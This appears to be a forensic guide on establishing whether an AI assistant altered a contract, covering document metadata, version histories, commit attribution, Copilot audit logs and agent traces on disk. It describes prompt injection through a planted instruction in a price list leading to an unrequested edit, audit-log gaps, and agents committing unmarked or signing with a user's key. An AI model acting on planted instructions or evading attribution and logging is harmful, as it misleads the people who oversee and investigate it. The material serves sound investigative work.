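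The zip archive may contain a better date. Word normally gives every file in the archive the same dummy date, 1 January 1980, whereas ordinary zip programs record when each file last changed. If `document.xml` has a real date and the other files are dated 1980, somebody probably edited the text outside Word, and the real date may show when, according to the computer's clock.

Opening the rewritten file in Word and saving it can remove some of these signs, because Word updates the last author, the modification date and the revision number, and packs the archive in its usual way. Word cannot restore the old rsids, because they are no longer in the file.

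| Trace | Edit made inside Word | File rewritten by a script |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked changes | Present if switched on and not yet accepted | Present only if the script wrote them |
| Author and date of a tracked change | Supplied through Word; the name may be wrong | Whatever the script supplied |
| Rsids | New value for the session, unless switched off | Old values, a value from the script, or none |
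| Last author, modification date, revision number | Updated on saving | May be left over from before the edit |
| Author of a new document | Usually the user name in Word | May be the library's default |

The table shows the results expected from the documentation and code. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the two methods on the same document. In the closest test, reported in *Attys Beware*, Garrie, Deutsch and Ward Doran (2025) asked several AI tools to create new office documents and then examined the metadata. All the tools produced false details, including authors, dates and comments. Using specialist forensic software, they also found made-up hash values, false version histories and inaccurate timestamps. They don't name the tools or say how many documents the tools created, and they did not test edits to existing files.

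Garrie and colleagues attribute the false details to hallucination, in which a model fills gaps with plausible guesses. Library defaults could explain some of them just as well. The false fields often named the developer of the code that created the file, and python-docx does much the same with its default author. An examiner can check this by creating a blank document with the library. If the same author, date and comment appear, the defaults are enough to explain them.

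Without published tests, examiners need to run their own. They can give a copy of the draft to the same version of the assistant, ask for a harmless change, and compare the unpacked files before and after. Repeating the test with tracked changes on and off takes a few minutes and covers the most likely variations.

### PDF files

The signed agreement is probably a PDF. Exporting a Word document to PDF drops the rsids and the tracked-change records, so the PDF can't replace the original file. It has its own properties, including an author, creation and modification dates, the program that made the original document (the "Creator") and the software that wrote the PDF (the "Producer"). Many PDFs store these details twice, in an older list of properties and in a block of XML called XMP. Some programs update only one of them, so a mismatch is a reason to look further.

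The Producer field can show that a script made the file. In *Detect AI-Generated PDFs*, Rogulia mentions receipts from ChatGPT plugins and payslips from Python scripts among the documents companies now receive. A Python library named in the field could indicate such a payslip, but it could also appear in a genuine one, because payroll and invoicing systems have used these libraries for years.

PDFs can also contain their own earlier versions. Some programs save incrementally, leaving the existing data in place and adding the changed parts and a new index at the end. Each saved version normally ends with the marker `%%EOF`. An examiner may be able to open the document as it was before the last change, perhaps with the old account number in clause 9, by deleting everything after an earlier marker in a copy of the file.

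A PDF can have two markers even if no one changed its content. PDFs arranged for fast viewing on the web have two from the start, and digitally signing a PDF or filling in a form usually adds another. A PDF with only one marker may still have been edited, because a full save rewrites the whole file and can discard the earlier versions.

### Editing time and revision counts

Word's total editing time mostly measures how long a document was open, not how long someone worked on it. Kenyon, a lawyer, points out in *The lack of forensic value of the document "statistics"* that the total keeps growing while the user watches television or sleeps. The Save As command can reset it to a few seconds. Kenyon gives the properties of one of his own files, in use for more than ten years, before and after a Save As. Both sets had a printing date about three years before the creation date. The file had more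 than 160 pages at the time, but one set gave 15 and the other 146.

Kenyon concludes that these figures have no forensic value, but Vestige, a digital forensics firm, considers it noteworthy when a five-page document shows two minutes of editing time or only one revision. Such figures can justify a closer look, but Save As alone could produce the short editing time.

Assistants make the editing time and revision number even harder to interpret. An assistant could make forty edits in a minute, and a script that never opens Word adds no editing time. The revision number normally rises by one with each save in Word, however much has changed, and python-docx leaves it unchanged. Low figures could therefore come from an assistant's edits, pasted text, a template or a renamed file.

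### Catching a forged date

Anyone who can edit XML can change the creation date in a .docx file, because `core.xml` stores it as plain text. Investigators usually detect the forgery from another date that the forger forgot to change or could not access.

In *Word Forensic Analysis And Compound File Binary Format*, Gungor constructs an example with the older .doc format. A suspect creates a document on 30 August 2018 and wants it to appear to date from February 2007. He changes the creation date in the file's summary data, and two common metadata tools then report 2007. Word still displays 2018 because it reads a second creation date stored elsewhere in the file. The suspect finds and changes that date too, then emails the document.

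The examiner has only the email and its attachment. The forged date includes seconds (16:15:19), whereas Word wrote the other dates in the summary data to the whole minute. The email also preserved the file's dates from the suspect's computer, which show a change on 11 September 2018, but the dates inside the document show a last save on 31 August. Someone may therefore have altered the file outside Word after that save, and the examiner would next want to search that computer.

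Gungor also warns that the operating system named in the file, Windows 7, doesn't prove the creation date false. Microsoft released Windows 7 in 2009, two years after the supposed creation date, but Word updates the operating system field at every save. A genuine document from 2007 would therefore also name Windows 7 if someone had saved it again in 2018.

The same method works on a .docx file. The examiner can compare the creation date with the dates of tracked changes and comments, the dates in the file's zip archive, and the date of the email that delivered the document. In *COPA v Wright*, the English case about who invented Bitcoin, timestamps from the writing tool Grammarly helped expose backdated documents. A cloud service's version history is often a stronger check, because the user cannot normally rewrite it.

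The user's own computer may hold another date. When someone closes a document, Word can store the file's location, the time and the reading position in the Windows registry, a database of settings, so that it can later offer to return to that place. In *Reading Location Position Value in Microsoft Word Documents*, La Grew (2025) scrolled through a test file to find out how Word records the position. The value includes a count of the characters before the first line visible when the document was closed.

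For the supplier agreement, that count could show whether clause 9 was on the manager's screen when the manager closed the file. Closing the agreement again at another page can replace the count, and a forger could change it by hand, as La Grew did in some of his tests. Even a genuine count would show only where the manager stopped scrolling, not whether the manager read the account number.

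## Reading version histories

A saved file is the result of many edits, and a version history may preserve the earlier steps. If the wholesaler kept its agreement in an online editor, an examiner may be able to find when the account number in clause 9 changed. The precision depends on what the software stores. Google Docs logs individual edits, SharePoint keeps whole saved versions, and Git, which most programmers use to track code, stores a snapshot on command.

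### Google Docs keeps a log of edits

Roussev and McCulley (2016), in *Forensic analysis of cloud-native artifacts*, studied the traffic between the browser and Google's servers to work out how Google Docs stores documents. They found that Google keeps a log of every editing action since the document's creation, mainly insertions and deletions, and rebuilds any version by replaying the log up to that point. While someone types, the browser can send actions to the server as often as every 150 milliseconds. If several people edit at once, the server merges their actions into one history.

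Each entry includes the time, the author's Google ID, a revision number, a session ID and the entry's position within that session. A new session begins whenever someone opens the document. For clause 9, the log might contain these two invented entries, laid out roughly as the researchers' export tool, kumodocs, would show them:

```
time                     user     rev  session  no.  action
2026-03-03 09:14:02.310  10764..  812  6f2a     40   ds {si: 10412, ei: 10419}
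2026-03-03 09:14:02.310  10764..  813  6f2a     41   is {ibi: 10412, s: "58830162"}
```

The code `ds` deletes the characters from position 10412 to 10419, and `is` inserts the new digits in their place. The `ds` entry records only positions, so the examiner has to replay the log up to revision 811 to read the old number.

Ordinary users see much less, because the version list in Google Docs shows only major revisions. One of the researchers' own documents had more than 5,100 logged revisions but only six major ones, while another had fewer than 1,000 logged revisions and 27 major ones. A comparison of two listed versions could therefore show the change in clause 9 mixed with hundreds of other edits.

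Deleted text stays in the log. Restoring an older version adds another entry, so an examiner can still recover what the document contained before the restoration. The log also has separate codes for making, accepting and rejecting suggested edits. Comments are harder to recover, because the log contains only their identifiers and Google's official interface does not return the text of deleted ones.

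Roussev and McCulley considered it safe for an investigator to open a Google document in editing mode, because the investigator can undo any accidental change. The investigator could still delete the whole document by accident. Working from a copy doesn't help, because the copy starts a new history.

Google's other editors work differently. Slides logs text character by character. For Sheets, the server sent the researchers each version as a finished web page without the formulas. This method could therefore show that a payment total had changed, but not whether someone had altered the formula behind it.

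The study is ten years old, and kumodocs relies on an interface that Google never documented, so an examiner should try the method on a test document first.

### Saved versions and commits

SharePoint stores a Word document as a series of complete files, each with a number, a time and the name of an account. An examiner can download the versions on either side of a change and compare them, but the versions don't record the order of the edits in between. When several people work at once, one version can combine their edits under a single name. Roussev and McCulley saw signs that Microsoft's servers kept a more detailed log for Word Online, but did not find a way to retrieve it.

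A Git commit records the state of a project's files, a message and the ID of the previous commit. Its own ID is a hash of all this, so altering an old commit changes the ID of every later one. Tamper-evident logs use the same principle. Git does not record the individual edits made between commits. If an assistant puts a wrong account number into a payment script at ten o'clock, and the developer edits the same file until noon before committing it, Git records both sets of edits as one change.

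Developers also rewrite their histories to tidy them. Squashing combines several commits into one, amending replaces the latest commit, and rebasing recreates commits on a new starting point. The originals normally survive for a few weeks on the developer's computer, where Git lists them in a record called the reflog.

| | Google Docs | SharePoint | Git |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest step | An insertion or deletion | A saved version | A commit |
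| What disappears | Detail in the visible list; the log itself appeared complete in 2016 | Versions trimmed under the library's limits | Commits that developers squash, amend or rebase, once the local copies expire |
| Who can delete | The owner can delete the document; Roussev and McCulley found no way to erase single entries | Anyone with ordinary editing permission, unless a hold or administrator prevents it | Anyone, in their own copy; the host's rules protect the shared one |
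| Best export | The raw log, through kumodocs or the browser's developer tools | Every version, plus the list of times and names | The developer's whole `.git` folder and a mirror clone of the shared repository |

An ordinary clone of a Git repository is not enough, because it leaves out the notes in which some tools record an assistant's work.

### Whose name the history shows

In Google Docs, the version history probably shows only the user's name. Google (2026) announced in April that only the user can see Gemini's suggested edits until the user approves them. According to Google's help page, users click "Insert" to add generated text and "Accept all" to apply suggested changes. The page doesn't specify whose name appears in the version history, but the user's click puts the text into the document, so the entry presumably has the user's ID. Its timestamp would show when the user clicked,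 even if Gemini had drafted the text earlier.

SharePoint probably names the user as well, because Copilot edits through the user's signed-in copy of Word. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot in Word*, Copilot turns on tracked changes with word-level precision and leaves them visible by default. A new account number should therefore appear as a separate change even if Copilot also edited the rest of the sentence. A test edit would show whose name is in the version list and on the tracked changes.

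Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who created the commit. They can differ, for example when a project's maintainer applies someone else's work. Both names come from settings that users can change, so neither proves who wrote or committed the change.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that assistants most often list themselves as co-authors. They add a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message such as `Co-Authored-By: Claude`, and leave the user as the author. Less often, the assistant is listed as the author, and some assistants leave no mark. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used these conventions to sort 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories.

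| Assistant | Name in the history | What the investigator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Google Docs | Probably the user | The time may be that of acceptance |
| Copilot in Word, on SharePoint | Probably the user | Tracked changes may give another name |
| Claude Code | Both: user as author, Claude as co-author | Users can replace the trailer with any text |
| Copilot coding agent | The assistant, as `Copilot` | Most of its commits also have a co-author |
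| Copilot in VS Code | The user, sometimes with Copilot as co-author | The setting and version at the time |
| Cursor | The assistant, as `cursoragent`, or a trailer | Users and administrators can turn the trailer off |
| Devin, Google Jules | The assistant, through its own bot account | People may have changed the code later |
| OpenAI Codex | Often only the user | Horikawa and colleagues excluded it because their rules could not identify its commits |

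In March 2026, Microsoft added an option to its code editor, VS Code, to list Copilot as a commit's co-author. The option was initially off. In April, Microsoft changed the default to cover all AI-generated code, including automatic completions, without a release note, It's FOSS reported. A developer who used Copilot the same way before and after the update could therefore have produced differently labelled commits.

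The co-author trailer can also be false. A faulty VS Code release added Copilot as co-author of a commit in a project of 3GPP, the mobile-telephony standards body, and the project set out to correct the message in *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*. Correcting a commit message creates a commit with a new ID, so an investigator would want to keep the original too.

A digital signature on a commit shows that someone with a particular key signed exactly that content. Checking signatures can expose an outsider who typed a developer's name into Git's settings, but an assistant running on the developer's computer may have access to the developer's key. If the assistant signs a commit with that key, the signature will be valid even if the developer never read the code.

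### How often attribution is missing or wrong

Most measurements come from pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of commits into a project. Horikawa and colleagues report that about 330 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests labelled as human work in the AIDev dataset contained explicit identifiers of an agent. This count doesn't include any requests whose identifiers someone had removed.

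*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to turn a proof from quantum computing theory into computer-checkable code, and its audit shows how a version history can undercount agent work. Of 2,778 commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents and another 324 had trailers naming an agent, so 28.4% were marked as agent work. The true share must be higher because, early in the project, agents on developers' computers committed under the developers' names without trailers. The team set up separate identities only later.

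Labelling a whole pull request as an agent's work can credit the agent with commits that people may have written. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 3,940 merged pull requests from four agents. On average, agents had written 78.8% of the commits in each request, but just 54.1% of the requests consisted entirely of agent commits. The study identified agent commits by account names and markers, so it would have counted an unmarked agent commit as human.

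*Between the Commits* (2026) mentions a dataset of 205 repositories with logged AI sessions, of which 117 had no commits attributed to AI. AI-assisted commits may have been left unmarked, but some of the sessions may never have led to a commit.

The content of a commit cannot reliably replace a missing mark. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures and trained detectors on what remained. On the full test set, where agents had written about 6% of the commits, the most precise detector found half of them, but two out of three commits it flagged bore the human label. (Some of those may have been unmarked agent work, which would make the detector look worse than it was.)

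Most of the signal came from the commit message. The median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. When the researchers compared Claude Code commits with human ones of similar size, their main detector ranked the agent's commit higher only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Such a detector could help an investigator choose which commits to read first.

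### Attribution line by line

Programmers trace a line of code with `git blame`, which finds the last commit that changed it. As Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes, this doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for filling that gap. A record lists ranges of lines, labels each as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation. To trace a line, an investigator uses `git blame` to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line.

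However, the model, the link and even the commit ID are optional, and the specification's shortest example just labels lines 1 to 50 of a file as AI. A record can include a hash of each range so that software can find code that has moved. The examples use murmur3, a fast hash that was not designed to resist deliberate forgery. Cursor lets each tool's developers decide where to store the records and what to do with them after a rebase.

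Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, records attribution as the assistant works. After each tool call that edits a file or runs a command, it compares the files with its previous checkpoint and marks the new lines as AI-written. It marks edits made between the assistant's runs as human, presumably including code that a developer pasted from a browser chatbot. When the developer commits, Git AI gathers the checkpoints into a Git note, which is text that can be attached to a commit without changing the commit's ID.

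A rebase or squash creates new commits, so Git AI has to rewrite its notes to match. Its known gaps include `git mv`, which renames files. The project has also acknowledged that squashes, rebases and contributions from copied repositories caused the tool to lose or misattribute several teams' notes, and says it has fixed those cases.

Git AI links a line of code to a whole session, which may cover unrelated tasks. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that links the line to the prompt that caused the change and the planning prompts just before it, because a prompt such as "go ahead" explains little by itself. The tool also keeps earlier conversations that changed the same line, which can help reveal a planted edit that a later cleanup would otherwise hide.

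Tracybot is designed to ignore small human edits. If a developer changes a block of AI-written code but the old and new versions score above 0.75 on a measure of text similarity, the tool still attributes the block to the assistant. This makes sense for formatting changes, but if a developer changed one account number in a longer block, the tool could also attribute that change to the assistant. In a survey of 24 people, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution in four of five scenarios. Participants also found the choice between human and agent too simple for code that both had worked on.

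Some records of AI edits never leave the developer's computer. Git AI keeps its checkpoints in the `.git` folder until the commit, and PyPI's *agent-trace CLI* describes a tool that writes its records to the user's home folder. Docs.rs' *agentdiff* describes another tool, which signs each record so that an investigator can detect later changes.

### What timing can suggest

Typing in Google Docs produces many short insertions, with pauses and corrections. A paragraph that appears in a single entry almost certainly wasn't typed there, but it could be an ordinary paste, as could a block of text under a single rsid. Roussev and McCulley's list of operation codes, which they describe as incomplete, has a code for inserting text but none for pasting it.

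The timing of the edit to clause 9 would prove very little on its own, because anyone can paste eight digits. The timing of edits across the whole agreement might be more useful. Forty different corrections in forty places within two seconds would point to software, such as an assistant or a script, or to one click that accepted a batch of suggestions. An investigator still could not tell from the log who had composed the corrections.

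Matching the inserted text to the assistant's proposals gives stronger evidence. *RECAP* (2026), a platform for studying how programmers use AI, looks for the edits that Copilot proposed in a chat among code changes within a five-minute window. It allows for small differences and classifies each edit as a full match, a partial match or unmatched. An investigator with the manager's transcript could do the same. If the assistant proposed the new account number at 9:13 and it appeared in clause 9 at 9:14, that would be far better evidence than the speed of the insertion.

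Large code changes also raise suspicion. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent signatures, and the researchers concluded that the available evidence could not settle the disagreement.

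### Replayed and simulated typing

DraftBack, a browser extension by James Somers, replays the Google Docs log to show how the text was written. Grammarly Authorship instead collects its own record while the user writes. It labels text by its apparent source, such as typing, pasting or AI, and can replay the session. The user has to switch it on beforehand, so it has no record of edits made while it was off.

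A replay shows how text entered a document, which may differ from how someone composed it. A person can read an assistant's answer on a phone and type it into the document. Software can also enter prepared text one character at a time, with irregular pauses, mistakes and corrections, so the history may look like a person typed it.

A history of old typing is harder to fake after a dispute begins, because the log adds new entries at the end with new dates. In *COPA v Wright*, the history kept by Overleaf, an online editor, showed recent work on supposedly old documents. If someone simulated the typing when the document was written, investigators need evidence from outside the document, such as a typing-simulation program on the computer or a chat that contained the finished text before the typing began.

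## Reading the assistant's own records

The version history may show that the new account number was added to clause 9 at 9:14, but it will probably list the manager as the editor. The assistant's own records can show whether an assistant was working on the agreement then and which other files it had read. How much they contain depends largely on where the assistant runs. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs in the cloud and gives the customer a short audit record of each exchange, while Microsoft stores the text of the exchange elsewhere. An agent on the user's computer can leave almost all of its records in one folder.

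### A Copilot audit record

Microsoft logs Copilot activity automatically for any organization that has auditing switched on. The record below is an invented, shortened example that covers the manager's request. Its fields come from Microsoft's current list, and its layout follows a sample in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview*, which describes an earlier form of the log.

```json
{
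  "CreationTime": "2026-03-03T09:13:48",
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "UserId": "purchasing@wholesaler.example",
  "CopilotEventData": {
    "AppHost": "Word",
    "Contexts": [{"Id": ".../Packaging-agreement.docx", "Type": "docx"}],
    "ThreadId": "19:Qk7...@thread.v2",
    "Messages": [
      {"Id": "1772529221040", "isPrompt": true, "JailbreakDetected": false},
      {"Id": "1772529228512", "isPrompt": false}],
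    "AccessedResources": [
      {"Name": "Packaging-agreement.docx", "Action": "Modify", "Status": "Success"},
      {"Name": "Price-list.docx", "Action": "Read", "Status": "Success",
       "XPIADetected": false}],
    "ModelTransparencyDetails": [{"ModelName": "...", "ModelVersion": "..."}]
  }
}
```

`CreationTime` is in UTC, although nothing in the field marks it as such. Word has often stamped tracked changes with local time marked as UTC, so an investigator should confirm both time zones before comparing the timestamps.

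`Operation` shows that the manager used one of Microsoft's own Copilots. Microsoft logs other companies' assistants under different values, and only if the customer has turned on pay-as-you-go billing. If the manager had used one of those, this log might be empty. `UserId` identifies the account under which Copilot worked, but not necessarily the person using it.

`AppHost` identifies the application. "Word" covers the chat pane and Copilot's commands in Word, while "WordOnCanvas" means that Copilot worked inside the body of the document. "WordOnCanvas" suggests that Copilot wrote text onto the page, but "Word" doesn't rule that out, because users can also use the pane to request edits.

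Two fields list files, and an investigator should read both. `Contexts` gives the document the user was working in. `AccessedResources` gives the files Copilot used, whether it read, created or modified each one, and whether that action succeeded. In Microsoft's sample record from December 2023, a user works with Copilot in AboutElephants.docx, but `AccessedResources` is empty and the file appears only under `Contexts`, so a search of `AccessedResources` alone would miss it.

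`Messages` usually pairs one prompt with one response, and `ThreadId` links the exchanges in a conversation. Using the message IDs as timestamps is risky, even though they look like clock times in milliseconds. The IDs in Microsoft's sample would translate to 8 May 2024, almost five months after the record's own date. Microsoft may have assembled the sample from more than one record.

The model's name and version matter because Copilot's behaviour differed between models in Måløy's tests, but the field that records them is also empty in the 2023 sample. If the manager had used a custom agent, the record could include the agent's ID, name and version. The `AISystemPlugin` field contains "BingWebSearch" when Copilot searched the web, which is another way for an outsider's text to reach the model.

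Two flags record detected attacks. `XPIADetected` records whether Microsoft's software found a "cross prompt injection attack", its term for planted instructions, in a file. A positive value beside the price list would give investigators an obvious place to look. `JailbreakDetected` records whether the software detected an attempt by the user to get around the assistant's restrictions in a prompt. A negative value means only that the detector found nothing, and Måløy's reworded prompts worked even after Microsoft's first fix. The earlier form of the log has neither flag, so a missing flag is not equivalent to a negative one.

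### What the record leaves out

The record contains neither the manager's request nor Copilot's reply. TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem* quotes Microsoft's guidance for investigators: "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text." Other Microsoft pages are less clear. According to Microsoft's page on Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across several applications, the audit log captures prompts and responses. But the documented fields contain only their IDs.

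Investigators can find the text of prompts and responses in two other places. One is eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding and exporting evidence, where they select the manager's mailbox and filter for "Copilot activity". This filter also returns exchanges with other AI applications, so they still have to match the times and the conversation. The other is the Activity Explorer in DSPM for AI, a data-security product, which displays prompts and responses to people with the right permissions. Security teams often search the CloudAppEvents table, which combines activity from many cloud services, but Lepakshi (2025) warns in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR* that it shows neither the prompt nor the response.

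None of the documented fields contains the text before or after an edit. The word "Modify" beside the agreement could mean forty corrections or one changed digit. The conversation in the mailbox may include the proposed wording or only a summary. The old account number therefore has to come from a saved version or a tracked change, and the investigator has to infer its connection to the Copilot record from the user, file and time. If the manager was also typing in the agreement at 9:13, the same records would fit an edit made by hand.

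For Cowork, eDiscovery covers more: full conversations, files Cowork created, the text of scheduled prompts, and any user-uploaded files the service still has. Microsoft's list of typical audit events includes creating a file in OneDrive on the user's behalf but doesn't mention changing an existing file. An organization that relies on Cowork for contract work should make a test edit to check whether Cowork logs such changes.

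### Scope, context and signal

In June 2026 Microsoft published *See What Happened*, an investigator's playbook for Copilot and its Azure AI services. Microsoft describes the method as a sequence of scope, context and signal. Investigators first find out who used the assistant, when, and through which service. Next they list what the assistant accessed, work out what data it may have exposed, and ask whether all this fits the expected behaviour. Finally, they weigh signals, such as an injection alert or an unusual volume of use, against the rest of the activity.

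In the supplier case, the investigator limits the search to the purchasing manager's account, in Word, on the morning of 3 March. The records should show that the assistant used the agreement and the price list as context. If they also list another supplier's contract, the investigator has found a possible source for the wrong digits before considering an attack. An investigator who started from an injection alert would be tempted to attribute every later event to the attacker.

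According to TechInformed, the playbook describes a positive jailbreak flag as a potential sign of an attack, not confirmation of one. More than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour are worth checking, but heavy users, automated work and testing can produce the same number. For Azure AI, the playbook describes searching for an alert about leaked credentials and an administrative action, such as listing access keys, within the same hour. Together they may show that someone is using the leaked credentials. The customer has to deal with exposed credentials even if no such action follows.

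These methods work better for data leaks than for altered documents. The playbook uses the list of files to determine the "blast radius", or how much information an incident may have exposed. The manager was allowed to open both the agreement and the price list, and one request to tidy a contract would produce far fewer than 50 events. The scope and context would therefore look normal even if the price list contained a planted instruction.

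The full method also requires several Microsoft security products and an administrator with broad permissions. A small wholesaler can do a simpler version by searching the audit log for Copilot interactions, exporting the results and filtering them by file name in a spreadsheet. Each row in the export may not represent a separate action, since Microsoft notes that a single action in Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom agents, can trigger several log entries.

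### When an expected entry is missing

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot let users access some files without creating an audit entry until Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025. Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. For activity before that date, a missing read entry is poor evidence that Copilot never opened a file.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found a different gap by checking the log against Microsoft's documentation. Researchers created an agent, changed its login requirements and conversation-logging settings, shared it and published it. After half an hour, the log contained only two kinds of entry for this work. Four documented kinds of event had still not appeared after 24 hours.

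Because those events were missing, someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving a record of either change. The anonymous conversations would not have appeared in the Copilot log either, because Microsoft creates entries there only for signed-in users.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by early October. Datadog's October test found all four events. In November, the two events for the changes to login and logging settings were missing again. They appeared occasionally or not at all in later tests that followed the same procedure. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Microsoft had also told Datadog that a fifth event Datadog had asked about was being logged as intended, and it changed the documentation to match.

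If the log has no entry for Copilot modifying the agreement, an investigator can use Datadog's method on a smaller scale by asking Copilot to make a harmless change to a test document, waiting a day and searching the log for that change. If the test change is missing too, the lack of an entry for the agreement is little evidence that Copilot didn't modify it. If the test change appears, the log is working now, but that doesn't prove it worked in March, because events were logged only intermittently in Datadog's tests.

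### An agent on the user's own computer

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines. It receives requests through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, sends them to a language model and carries out the model's tool calls on the computer. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces it leaves on disk.

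The researchers installed one version of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire disk they could copy. They read the source code to learn where the program might store data. Then they saved an image of the disk, performed one action, such as sending a request, and saved another image. They used software to compare each pair of images for files that OpenClaw or the system had created, deleted, renamed or changed, and for altered timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had entered.

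Because they knew exactly what had happened between two images, they could connect each trace to the action behind it. An examiner with a seized laptop has only the final state, but can use their catalogue to find the same files. Most are in a hidden folder named `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort them into five "planes", which work as a checklist:

| Plane | Main files in OpenClaw | What to look for after an edit |
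|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | Reasoning text in the session transcripts | Why the model appears to have chosen the edit |
| Identity and configuration | `openclaw.json` and its backups; instruction files in the workspace | The model, its permissions, and recent changes to either |
| Knowledge and recall | `MEMORY.md`, daily memory notes, the user profile, a search database | A stored instruction or a wrong account number |
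| Communication | Messages in the transcripts; files in `media/inbound/` | The request, and the price list as it arrived |
| Actions and effects | Tool calls in the transcripts; scheduled jobs in `cron/` | The edit, and whether anyone had just asked for it |

The session transcripts are the richest source and contribute to several planes. OpenClaw writes them as JSONL, a format in which each line is a separate record. If an agent of this kind had edited the unpacked agreement, two invented and simplified lines might read:

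```json
{"type": "toolCall", "id": "call_17", "name": "edit", "arguments": {"path": "agreement/word/document.xml", "oldText": "20417735", "newText": "58830162"}}
{"role": "toolResult", "toolCallId": "call_17", "isError": false, "timestamp": "2026-03-03T09:13:52Z"}
```

Unlike the Copilot audit record, this pair contains the old number, the new number and the result. Gruber and Hilgert suggest using such entries to rebuild a file's earlier contents. The method recovers only what the agent read or wrote through its tools, so it misses anything the user changed in another program.

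The same call ID also appears in OpenClaw's runtime logs, outside the main folder. If a call is in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have altered the transcript. OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old early in its startup, so restarting the agent to diagnose a problem can destroy this evidence. Transcripts of deleted conversations last longer, because OpenClaw removes the conversation from its index but only renames the transcript, adding ".deleted" and the time.

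When the main agent starts a subagent for part of a task, the subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instructions as messages from the user. An investigator who finds an instruction there to replace the account number might wrongly blame the manager. Links in the session index, or the tool call that started the subagent, can reveal the real sender.

The transcript also doesn't show what the manager saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends only the final answer to the chat and hides the reasoning and tool details, although all of it is on the disk. An examiner could therefore easily find an edit that the manager never saw because the chat showed only "The agreement is ready."

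The reasoning text needs particular care because OpenClaw saves whatever the model's provider returns. For current leading models, including Claude and Gemini, that is a summary with an encrypted version of the rest. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. A summary that refers to an instruction in the price list gives the examiner a good lead, but the instruction may have caused the edit even if the summary doesn't mention it.

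### The same request can leave different traces

Forensic examiners often test an explanation by repeating an action and checking whether the same traces appear. Gruber and Hilgert could not get identical behaviour from the OpenClaw agent even after fixing every condition they controlled. When they asked it for a reminder, for example, it could create a scheduled job or add a line to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a task file it checks periodically. An examiner who looked only for scheduled jobs could wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for the reminder.

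The paper gives three reasons why runs of OpenClaw differ. The model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different tool calls. The text OpenClaw assembles for the model also changes as its memory and workspace files change, and outside services may return different answers at different times. The locations of configuration files, stored credentials and folders stayed the same between runs, while the reasoning, the sequence of tools and the agent's own memory notes varied.

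This makes a single reconstruction weak evidence in either direction. Suppose a planted instruction produces the edit 30% of the time. One rerun would fail to reproduce the edit 70% of the time, five independent reruns would all fail about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten would all fail about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the examiner has restored the original conditions. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full text it assembled for the model, and the user may have edited the memory files since.

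The study covers only one version of one fast-changing program on one operating system. The researchers examined the disk but not the computer's memory or network traffic, and they didn't test how long the traces last. To check whether the five planes apply more widely, they compared them with published lists of traces from two other systems, and everything on those lists fitted.

### Earlier studies and logs of model calls

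One of those systems was AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran three tasks in a Windows virtual machine and captured its disk, memory and network traffic. The disk showed when someone had installed AutoGen, and the traffic showed encrypted connections to OpenAI's servers. The model's responses appeared in memory, but not consistently.

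From that, the researchers could tell that someone had used AutoGen, but not what it had produced. The user's first prompt survived in the script that started the agents. After that, one agent replied to another in the user's place, and the researchers could not reliably separate a person's prompts from an agent's. AutoGen once had a logging function, but its developers had deprecated it by the time of the study.

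The other comparison was ChatGPT's mobile app, which Dragonas and colleagues examined in 2024. According to Gruber and Hilgert's summary, the phone held conversations, uploaded files, voice recordings and the model version, but no reasoning and no record of tools run on the device. This is unsurprising for an ordinary chat app, because the user has to copy the text into the contract. An investigator could use the phone to show that ChatGPT had supplied a sentence, but would need the document's own history to show who inserted it.

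A company that builds its own assistant can log the exact input and output of each call to the model. Such a log would preserve the assembled text that OpenClaw discards, including any instruction from the price list. In *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis*, Chernyshev and colleagues (2024) propose this logging for applications that may face prompt injection. They also tested 13 models on finding injected prompts in these logs that led to malicious database queries. Some were potentially useful, depending on the settings. A model analyzing the logs would also read the attacker's text, so a person should check its findings against the original entries.

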